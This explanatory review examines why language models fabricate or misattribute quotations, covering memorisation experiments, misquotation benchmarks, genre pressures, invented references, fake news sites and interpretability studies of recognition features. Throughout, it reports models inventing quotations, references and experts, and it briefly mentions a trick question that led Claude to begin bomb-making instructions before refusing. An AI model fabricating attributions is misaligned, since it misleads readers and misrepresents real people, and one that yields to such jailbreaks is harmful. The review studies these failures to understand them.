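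Performance in one direction can be a poor guide to performance in the other. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on text into which they had inserted chat logs with usernames. Each user's messages reflected a persona, meaning a set of personal traits, but the logs didn't list those traits. The models did little better than chance at choosing a username's persona from ten options, but their accuracy at choosing a persona's username from ten reached 34% for logs they had seen 64 times.

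There appears to be no published counterpart to AttriBench for this second direction, in which researchers match people by fame, ask models for their words and check every quotation. The closest test concerns scripture. Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025), in *IslamicEval 2025*, gave six model set-ups 251 questions about Islam in Arabic and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and from hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. Specialists in Islamic studies then marked each quotation as correct or incorrect, using six authoritative collections for the hadiths. One of the set-ups used retrieval. These are the results for the other five:

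| Model | Qur'an quotations | Correct | Hadith quotations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted for Arabic | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Every model quoted the Qur'an more accurately than the hadiths. Mubarak and colleagues say this is because the Qur'an is fairly short and has a standard wording, while the hadith collections are much larger and more variable. We would also expect this result if exact recall depends on how often the same words appeared in a model's training data.

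Llama 3.1 8B reproduced about three hadiths correctly but offered 564, more than two per answer. Qwen3-8B was nearly as inaccurate but offered only 55. Poor recall doesn't by itself stop a model from quoting or determine how much it quotes. The prompt asked for quotations, so these counts are weak evidence of what the models would do unasked.

The specialists also supplied the correct text wherever a false quotation was close enough to a real one. In the test portion of the data, about two thirds of the false quotations had no valid correction. Those are best classed as fabricated, and the rest as altered. The proportions may not carry over to other material, because the models were small and even a wrong vowel mark counted as an error.

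*When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* (2026), from IslamicEval, describes the successor test, which marks the quoted words, the chain of narrators and the claimed source separately. This should make it possible to tell a fabricated hadith from a genuine one with the wrong source. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that missing references, such as a bare "The Prophet said", were more common in chatbots' answers than wholly fabricated content. But a hadith without a reference is harder to check, so some fabrications may have gone undetected.

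The evidence on living politicians is looser. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, the chatbots wrongly attributed quotations to public figures "hundreds of times", Claude most often. Claude attributed a quotation about campaigning to Raul Grijalva, an Arizona congressman who had never said the words and had died months earlier. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of quotations in the answers.

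### How often a sentence must recur

Famous people's words appear in more places than other people's, so fame and repetition are hard to separate in ordinary training text. The main experiment by Wei and colleagues separates them. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same corpus, but added passages to it for one model in each pair. They assigned each passage at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so any systematic difference in recall between these groups must come from repetition.

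An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probability to the true wording of Wikipedia passages when its training data contained four copies of them. Differences in exact reproduction began to show only at 16 copies. A few copies may therefore produce the partial learning that leads to altered quotations.

The 16-copy threshold depends on the size of the corpus. When the researchers inserted the same passages into a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the models memorised them less well, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the corpus. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens correspond to 2,400 in 15 trillion, the amount of text on which Meta trained Llama 3. The threshold for a large commercial model is probably well below 2,400, since larger models memorise from fewer copies. Still, a typical AttriBench quotation,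 which appears with its author's name on only 30 to 36 pages, may be too rare for reliable recall.

Further copies of a passage improve recall, but with diminishing returns. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirms Carlini and colleagues' 2023 finding that the chance of exact recall rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Recall also depends on when the copies appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer had them memorised. When they inserted all the copies in the last quarter, the model recalled more than when they spread them out.

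With the number of copies fixed, smaller models showed no noticeable difference in how well they memorised passages from popular and unpopular books, and larger models showed only a slight one. Wei and colleagues had expected models to memorise passages from popular books better, because people discuss those books more. If quotations behave like these passages, a famous person's words are easier to recall mainly because they are repeated more often, and a rarely repeated remark by a famous person should be nearly as hard to recall as anyone else's. Such remarks are obvious candidates for fabrication, because the training data contains a lot about the speaker but few copies of the remark.

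Recall also depends on what the prompt contains. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into training data and then asked the model for details such as the person's university. When the prompt included the preceding part of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model was right nearly every time after training on 16 copies. When the prompt included only the name, accuracy fell sharply. Requests for quotations often resemble the second case, since they give a name and perhaps a topic but none of the surrounding text.

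At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of a biography answered name-only questions better than the one trained on exact duplicates. By analogy, a model should be good at recalling the opinions of someone whose views many articles restate, but the restatements wouldn't give it the person's exact words. If asked for a quotation, it could easily present a fair summary in quotation marks. Nobody seems to have tested this with quotations, though it would be a simple extension of the experiment.

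A perfect quotation doesn't prove that the model was trained on that exact sentence. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers removed memorised sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still completed some of them word for word. When the researchers repeated the training five times, the model completed a core set of these sequences every time and others only in some runs. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set out to replicate the result and found that the texts a model completes word for word include many software licences, which are highly formulaic. A model might reproduce a proverb-like quotation in the same way, from near-copies and common phrasing, but it would not reproduce an unusual sentence this way.

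Experimenters can attribute recall to repetition only if they exclude text the model could already complete. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) screens book excerpts with a separate model, discards those that model appears to have memorized, and repeats the rest between 1 and 128 times. The same precaution would be useful in a test of quotations.

### When a common association displaces a rarer one

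A model can see a sentence often enough in training to learn it and still produce a more common one in its place. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes how this happens. Suppose two prompts share most of their wording, X, and differ only in a short part, a or b. The correct continuation is Y for X with a, and Z for X with b. If X with a is much more common in training, the model learns a strong link from X to Y, and b has too little influence to override it. The model then produces Y for both prompts.

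In the imaginary example, hundreds of articles might report what the hydrologist Henrik Aas said about rivers, while only a few report what the hydrologist Dora Quill said. The question "What did the hydrologist Dora Quill say about rivers?" differs from the more common question about Aas only in the name. A model affected by overshadowing would answer by attributing one of Aas's sentences to Quill.

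The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data, because no one can count every way natural text expresses a fact. More frequent facts displaced less frequent ones, even though the correct fact was also in the data. The effect depends on the ratio between the two facts' frequencies, not simply on how rare the correct one is. Adding copies of the correct fact may not help if copies of the competing fact increase at the same rate.

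The mechanism is consistent with ChatGPT's error in the broadcasters' audit, when it attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's words about the minerals deal to the better-known Volodymyr Zelensky. It hasn't been established as the cause, and AttriBench can't show whether it was, because it controls for the fame of the true author but not of the person most likely to be credited by mistake. A suitable test would keep the true speaker the same and vary how often another speaker appears with similar words.

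A model can also learn a text without learning who wrote it. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one detail from a document but not another. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in references to medical papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced references to real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but named the correct authors less than half as often.

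### Famous misquotations in the training text

Some quotations are plentiful but wrong in the training text, unlike the cases so far, where the text was correct but sparse. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer that is highly probable given the training text an *imitative falsehood*. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. More than half of the questions had passed a filter that selected for errors by GPT-3, so the 58% is a poor guide to how truthful the model was on ordinary questions.

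The comparison between model sizes is better evidence of copying. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, but did better on questions with the same form that didn't involve misconceptions. A model that learns its training text more thoroughly should also learn more of the text's errors. Lin and colleagues also list some later models, trained with human feedback or able to search the web, that improved with size.

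Sixteen of the questions concern misquotations. Researchers developing ways to correct models have often used these questions, and their papers print the uncorrected answers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) includes an answer that George Washington "famously said, 'I cannot tell a lie'", a line that comes from his biographer Mason Locke Weems. Other answers in the paper attribute George Santayana's sentence "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato, and the well-known definition of insanity to Albert Einstein. In *Truth Forest* (2023), LLaMA 2-Chat answered that Paul Revere shouted "The British are coming!" By that paper's count, it answered at least eight of the 16 questions falsely.

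All of these errors are common among people, so the models could have copied them. Other errors on the same set of questions don't look copied, even though the questions were designed to provoke copying. Asked what Mark Twain said about false reports of his death, the 2023 model answered that he was not dead but only sleeping, which is neither the real remark nor the popular version of it. In *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), LLaMA 2-Chat credited "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" to Twain, though people usually credit it, wrongly, to Sigmund Freud.

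Newer models have evidently learned some of the corrections, though not always well. In *REAL* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct noted that there is no evidence that Einstein made the remark about insanity. It also wrote that people often attribute "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" to Friedrich Nietzsche without definite evidence. Virginia Woolf's character says the line in the film *The Hours*, and people usually misattribute it to the real Woolf. The model had apparently learned how people debunk a quotation and filled in a plausible name.

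*Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which compares ways of training a model to be safe, includes a more recent failure. One version of the model had to say what Darth Vader tells Luke in *The Empire Strikes Back*. Its written reasoning stated that the exact quotation was the key information to provide, but it answered "Luke, I am your father", the popular misquotation of "No, I am your father." Reasoning about the need for accuracy couldn't help if the misquotation was more probable. This is one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate a contrast with another version of the model.

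A good score on such questions is now hard to interpret. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Wei and colleagues found that even a single copy of a test question in the training text can raise a model's accuracy on some tests. A model may answer the question about Einstein correctly because the test was in its training text, and still repeat misquotations that the test doesn't cover.

An error must also be common for a model to copy it. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* checked whether the medical references that models fabricated were already circulating in the literature, and found that they were usually new. There were many errors to examine, since 35.3% of responses from the five models first released in 2026 contained a fabricated reference. False quotations attributed to little-known people are probably more like these references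 than like the line about insanity, because misquotations of such people are rarely common enough for a model to learn.

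## Controlled tests: how the type of text calls for a quotation

In the tests described so far, someone asked a model for a quotation or for the name of its author. But people often ask for something else, such as a news story, and the model includes a quotation in it. According to the genre-template hypothesis, the type of text is itself a cause of invented quotations. News stories usually quote people, press releases quote the chief executive, obituaries quote a friend or colleague, and legal briefs quote earlier judgments. Chapters of self-help books often open with a line from someone famous. A model that has learned these patterns will reach points where a quotation is by far the most likely thing to come next.

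News writers have good reason to quote people directly. *DirectQuote* (2021), a paper presenting a collection of quotations from news articles, explains that direct quotations make a story's claims more credible and easier to trace.

### A flood story with no interviews

Suppose a user asks for a 400-word news story about last night's flood in Marlow Ferry, an imaginary town, and supplies nothing else.

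| Point in the story | What usually comes next | What the model could write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | A headline | A note that it has no facts about the flood |
| After two paragraphs on the damage | A reaction from someone in charge | A blank for the user to fill, or "The mayor did not comment", which is also invented |
| After an opening quotation mark | What a mayor would say after a flood | Nothing that fits, since "I have no record of this" would read as the mayor's own words |
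| After the closing mark and "said the mayor" | The mayor's name | No name, which leaves the false words in place |

The model can easily decline at the start, but declining gets harder as the story goes on. By the time it writes "said the mayor", it has already invented the quotation and only has to add a name. If the town is real and the model has learned who its mayor is, it attributes the quotation to a real person. Otherwise it may make up the name too. The example shows how a template could produce an invented quotation, but not how often this happens, because a model that reasons before it answers could notice the problem before it starts writing.

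Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Write a news article about the founding of OpenAI." The prompt didn't mention quotations, but the articles contained them. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed a sentence from OpenAI's founding statement to Elon Musk. It attributed another sentence from the statement to Sam Altman in one article and apparently to Greg Brockman in a second. The two versions differ slightly, so at least one also alters the original wording.

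The model had evidently memorised much of the statement, so it didn't need to make up the words. But news stories tend to quote people rather than documents, which may be why the model turned an organisation's statement into a quotation from its founders. Aerni and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and others in their list are correct. They didn't count how often a request for news produced a quotation, or how many of the quotations were false.

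### When the format requires an answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the input and the question the same and changed only the answer format. In one set of trials, models received a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe the public reaction. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in the required fields of a structured form. The format mattered much less for most of the other 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made up a reaction in 98% of trials in prose and 90% with the form.

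In a second set of trials, the task was to fill in a form about a customer support call that nobody had transcribed. The form had a required field for a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation and wrote "no quote available" instead. Three Claude models didn't invent any quotations either. Two refused to fill in the form, and the third returned its own form, in which it wrote that there was not enough data.

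This is the most direct test of a required quotation, and it counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. An empty slot doesn't force a capable model to invent someone's words. Usman points out that a text field, unlike a fixed list of moods, has room for a disclaimer. A news story has room for one too, but a disclaimer would spoil the story. The support ticket also included a warning that there was no transcript, while the request for a flood story has no such warning. An experimenter could test whether the warning matters by adding a sentence to the news request saying that nobody has interviewed the mayor.

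Weaker models may behave differently. The support-call trials covered only the four commercial models. In the trials with the social media post, Usman gave five open-weight models a form with a field for a representative reaction and used software that forced them to follow it. None of the models ever left the field blank, although the form allowed it.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *QUILL*, marked a place in a text and asked models to supply a famous quotation for it. The models often produced sentences that no famous person had said, or named the wrong author. The scoring method helps to explain why a false quotation can seem right. To measure how well a quotation q suits its context, the researchers calculate

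PPL(text after the slot | text before the slot, q)

where PPL, or perplexity, measures how surprising a language model finds the text. A lower value means a better fit. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone ever said q, so a fabrication can fit as well as a real quotation, and the researchers have to score authenticity separately. Because the task always demanded a quotation, it can't show how much the demand itself contributed.

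Supplying source material seems to change the kind of errors models make. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok. They found hallucinations in 30% of the outputs, but most didn't involve invented people, organisations or numbers. A typical error was to present a source's opinion as a general statement, which removes a real speaker rather than inventing one. This fits the idea that a template calling for a quotation is most likely to produce an invented one when the model has no source material to fill it. But the study didn't test the same task without documents.

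### Questions that assume someone spoke

A question can also create a slot for a quotation. Someone who asks "What did the mayor say at the flood meeting?" assumes that the mayor spoke there, which linguists call a presupposition. *CREPE* (2022), a set of questions with false presuppositions, treats correcting the presupposition as the right response because such questions have no direct answer. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) notes that people in conversation tend not to examine what a speaker presents as shared knowledge.

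In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured a similar weakness. They made more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six open-weight models gave false information in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash on a smaller set of made-up technical terms, at 6% and 42%. When asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

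Jung and Gonen suggest that models do worse on open-ended questions because these allow more plausible answers than questions about a date or place. If so, requests for quotations should be especially risky, since many sentences would be plausible. But the pattern is much clearer for technical terms than for made-up events and titles, where several models did worse on questions about places than on questions about meanings.

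Neither study tests how a model responds when asked what a real person said at a real event that the person didn't attend, and no published test seems to. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) uses a related method, planting fictional experts such as "Professor Eleanor Vance" to see whether a model accepts them. A test for quotations could name a real speaker and make only the occasion false.

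### Invented references

Researchers have measured invented academic references far more thoroughly than invented quotations. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and checked them against three databases. When he asked about the same topics without requesting references, 3,030 answers contained no recognisable reference. Models evidently don't add formal references to every kind of answer, so an invented reference depends on something in the request that calls for one.

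The share of references that Naser classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are probably too high because they include near-matches to real papers, and 71 of the 75 near-matches checked were real. Counting near-matches as real gives a range of 9.3% to 23.8%.

Asking for references also tends to make an answer longer, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Naboulsi, who found that post-trained models fabricated more when asked for citations, also tested a request for a longer answer. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 28.4 percentage points more than asking for a longer answer did, or by 12.6 points more in his preregistered analysis. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

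His results for base models don't fit the genre hypothesis well. If models learn templates in pre-training, base models should follow them too, but most of those he tested fabricated less when asked for citations. Post-training may matter more, because it teaches a model to supply what a user asks for. However, a base model that receives a question isn't continuing an academic paper. A fairer test would give it the first half of a paper or news story and let it continue.

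The place where a reference has to go may matter as well. Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024), in *This Reference Does Not Exist*, gave models the titles and abstracts of 20 papers and asked for ten citations in three formats. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Citations with real titles |
|---|---|
| List relevant papers | 66% |
| Write a section on related work | 72% |
| Add citations to an existing discussion | 37.5% |

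The two older models in the study also did worse when adding citations to an existing discussion than when listing papers. An added citation has to support a claim already in the text, so fewer real papers will fit. The lawyer in *Noland v. Land* used ChatGPT similarly, to "enhance" a brief he had already drafted. Byun and colleagues suspect poor prompt design was partly to blame for the low scores, and the study is too small to settle the matter.

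Models often build invented references from real parts. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, found that 385 of 450 references from an early ChatGPT didn't exist. In the invented ones, the journal was often real, the volume and issue matched the year, and the authors were real researchers, though some worked in unrelated fields. Most of the references that did exist were to Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess.

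In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million papers for invented references. They compared the number of untraceable references with the level before ChatGPT and estimated that four large collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. In the collection where they traced the names, authors credited in invented references were 22% less likely to match any known researcher than those in real references. Those who did match had published 69% more than researchers credited in comparable real references. Invented references thus tend to credit people who are either nonexistent or prominent. The false news stories in *VEX-Bench* had a similar mixture of speakers.

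References are easier to study than quotations because large databases list most academic papers. No database lists everything people have said, so a checker who can't find a quotation may not be able to prove it false. A reference with one wrong word in the title still leads to the paper, but one wrong word makes a quotation inexact. People also usually ask for references, whereas a model can add a quotation to a news story unasked. The rate of false references is therefore a poor estimate of the rate of false quotations, though similar pressures may affect both. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would ask for the same news story with no quotations, two or five, and count the false ones.

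### Experts who do not exist

In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published a story quoting an executive director who also does not exist.

Techdirt's repost links to the stories. One is about police use of surveillance cameras, a natural subject for EFF. Another is about an Alabama family whose son is missing in Japan, and a third is about a 3D model of a video-game character. A reporter would have little reason to call a digital-rights group about either of those two. It looks as though each story had a place for an expert's quotation, and the system filled it with an organisation that news stories often quote, then added a name.

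Invented quotations attributed to real EFF staff also seem to fit the organisation better than the individual. In September 2025, EFF reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had published invented quotations from two of its staff, Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin. Both quotations contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card". The site's editor blamed AI tools and said non-existent quotations were a particular problem with EFF. If so, the reason may be that stories about digital rights so often include a comment from EFF.

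Outsiders don't know what instructions these sites gave their software, and someone may have asked for made-up experts. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), a test of fake-news detectors, uses a prompt that tells a model to add invented organisations or "named professionals" to make a story more structured and coherent. Press Gazette reports that public relations firms also offer journalists fake experts, apparently with AI-generated answers. But such a firm would gain little by promoting a non-existent employee of EFF. Sites probably use other false names to attract readers. The Columbia Journalism Review found a site that published made-up quotations under the byline of the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour.

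*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied AI-detection software to long quotations. The software flagged quotations as AI-written in 23.9% of the articles it also flagged for AI use, and in 3.4% of those it classed as human-written. These quotations aren't necessarily false, since a press officer may have drafted a statement with AI and the named speaker may have approved it.

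### Imitating a voice

A model can learn a person's style from their writing and from imitations of it, even if it has memorised none of the sentences. If Dora Quill often describes rivers as if they were bookkeepers, a model could write hundreds of new sentences that sound like her, almost none of them on record. Readers who know her style may be the easiest to fool, because they judge a quotation partly by how it sounds.

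Users who ask for a parody or a short story want the model to invent quotations. Someone who asks for a comic speech by a politician knows that the politician never gave it, and the quotation marks are part of the joke. Readers will take quotation marks literally in an answer to a factual request. A model may produce very similar text in both cases, and once someone copies a line without its label, readers can't tell whether it came from fiction or a factual answer. Some developers have rules about fictional quotations from real people.

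Some evidence suggests that models draw more on stored text when the request is factual. Aerni and colleagues measured the share of each output made up of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. This share was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing. It was also almost twice as high for news articles about events before a model's training ended as for articles about later events, which the prompts could label as fictional. The measure includes stock phrases as well as memorised sentences, and it doesn't show whether the quotations in factual articles were real.

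The wording of a request can also encourage genuine quotation. *According to* (2023) found that prompts containing the phrase "According to" led models to quote more from their training text. In a manual check, answers with more quoted text contained fewer hallucinations. Such a phrase can therefore help if the model has memorised something suitable, but could lead it to invent a quotation if it hasn't.

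## Experiments inside models: recognising a name and matching words to a speaker

When a model credits Dora Quill with a sentence that no source contains, one can't tell from the output alone whether the model had none of her words stored, failed to retrieve them, or answered only because her name was familiar. Researchers have begun to distinguish these possibilities by reading and altering models' internal activity, though mostly using questions with one-word answers.

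### How a model recalls a fact

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which is updated by a stack of *layers*. Each layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward* part, which works on each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so anything it has stored about a person must reach that position to affect the answer.

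*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this route in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The researchers gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked attention between chosen tokens to see which connections the answer depended on. Blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect concentrated in earlier layers.

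The researchers concluded that recall takes three steps. Early layers gather information about the subject at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, here ownership, then passes to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick out one attribute of the subject and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

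To see what information builds up at the name, the researchers converted the vector there into a ranked list of vocabulary words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward parts in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, so those parts produced most of the related words. But the right answer was seldom near the top. When attention heads extracted it, it had ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads had to select it from many loosely related words.

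This selection can be imprecise. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that the model adds up contributions from several kinds of attention head. Some respond mainly to the name and can extract attributes irrelevant to the question. Others respond mainly to the relation and don't favour the subject's own attribute. After "plays the sport of", they would promote sports in general, whoever the athlete is. The second kind may explain why a model with nothing stored about a person still produces an answer of the right type.

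### Why a date fits this account better than a sentence

To complete "Dora Quill was born in", a model has to produce only a year, which takes one or a few tokens. Moving information once from the name to the end of the prompt could supply all or most of that answer. Geva and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so "Wash" counted as "Washington".

A model makes at least 25 predictions to write a 25-word sentence, and the three steps describe only the first. For the later predictions, it probably relies less on the name and more on the quoted words it has already written.

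The information that accumulates at a name is also more useful for imitating a person than for quoting them. Words such as "river", "flood" and "dam" would help a model to imitate Quill, but they don't record the order in which she used them. This is an inference. The method produces a ranked list of single words, which can't display a stored sentence even if the vector contains one in some form.

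### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* tests whether a model has an internal signal for names it can recall something about. Researchers call this *entity recognition*, where an entity is any particular person, place, work or organisation. The researchers took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore describe the model's performance rather than the entity's fame, although a lucky guess about a song's genre could still put the song in the wrong group.

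To find the signal, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a model's vector x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. For every feature, the researchers calculated the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. They repeated this for each kind of entity and kept the features with the highest minimum difference across kinds, so that a feature specific to basketball would not be selected.

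The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to familiar names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unfamiliar-name features responded to these songs more often and the familiar-name features less often, as expected if the features track what the model has learned.

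The researchers then tested steering on the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, by asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. When the researchers strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature, refusals rose to almost 100% for every kind of entity. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly.

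The researchers found these features in the base model, before any training to decline. Pre-training seems to have taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to have connected this distinction to declining to answer. The features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract facts normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature reduced that attention, even when the name was known.

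But the steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the model's usual activity vector at those layers, and the effect did not grow steadily with strength. In one example, the question was where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The answer without steering was Berlin, and moderate steering produced a reply that the model had no access to such information. A setting within the range chosen for the main test produced a description of him as a professional soccer player, although the players in the data set are basketball players. At still higher settings, the model's text began to break down.

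Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects. The signal may be spread over more features in these models, or the chosen features may have been less suitable. All three models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial assistants of 2026, so the near-total refusal in Gemma 2 2B is a poor guide to how the same change would affect those larger models.

A model can also recognise a name and still give a wrong answer. The researchers looked separately for a feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when a chat model did answer. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the best feature they found in Gemma 2B would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also responded to statements in news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. When someone requests a quotation, a signal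 that the model lacks the answer would be more useful than one about the name.

### Claude's default to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of the model from 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than the original's components. They used it to trace which features influenced which others on a single prompt, then tested the result by changing the features in the real model.

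In one test, the researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sport Michael Batkin plays. When the model continued the text, as a base model would, it produced "pickleball". When it answered as an assistant, it produced an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features active on any chat prompt, so they appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. Sports-related features also pushed the model towards naming a sport, but more weakly.

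The same question about Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. To test this, the researchers strengthened the familiar-name and known-answer features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

Without any steering, the model gave a false answer when asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and very famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the familiar-name and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and were suppressing the "can't answer" group. When the researchers substantially suppressed those familiar-name and known-answer features, the model eventually declined to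 answer.

The model did decline when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who has written papers, including this study as a co-author, but whose name is much less well known. None of the known-answer features identified earlier were active. When the researchers switched them on, the model made up an answer about Batson too, and stronger activation increased the effect.

The two questions differ only in the name, so the comparison suggests that the model answered about Karpathy because it had learned his name well, even though it couldn't answer correctly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary, describes how this misfire can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In Karpathy's case, the researchers think the model also associated him with deep learning and chose the paper for that reason. Knowing something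 about a person can make a false answer more plausible without making it more accurate.

The result also resembles a misattributed quotation more than a fabricated one, because the model attributed a real title to the wrong author. With no suitable title for Karpathy, it apparently used one from his field.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. They had to change features by large amounts relative to their normal activity, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Familiarity is linked to answering in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B, but the details evidently vary between models. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature in Gemma produced a refusal even about a well-known basketball player, but the corresponding change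 in Haiku was not enough to stop it answering about Jordan. Strengthening familiar-name features had little effect on refusals in Gemma, whereas in Haiku it helped to produce the invented sport.

Two other cases in Anthropic's research may bear on quotations, because they involve longer text. In the first, a trick question led Claude to start giving bomb-making instructions, and it refused only after finishing a sentence. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to features that promote grammatical and coherent text. If similar features are active between quotation marks, a model may finish a false sentence before it can say that it has no source. In the second case, Claude chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with that word. The researchers saw such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Nobody has traced how a model produces a fabricated quotation, but it might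 also plan the ending, which would help the quotation sound finished.

### A prediction about moderately famous people

These experiments did not test quotations, but they suggest that the people most exposed to invented ones are those who are well known enough for a model to recognise but have few widely repeated sentences. This inference assumes that familiarity with a name switches off the model's default to decline, and that exact recall depends on how often the words recur in training. Examples may include scientists whose findings get more coverage than their remarks and officials whom reporters usually paraphrase.

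Suppose r is the chance that the model recognises a name well enough to answer, and q is the chance that it then recalls a real quotation exactly. If it quotes whenever it recognises the name and declines otherwise, the chance of a false quotation is r × (1 − q). The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Imaginary person | Name recognised (r) | Exact words recalled (q) | False quotation | Declines |
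|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much-quoted president | 0.99 | 0.70 | 30% | 1% |
| A hydrologist often named in the news | 0.90 | 0.10 | 81% | 10% |
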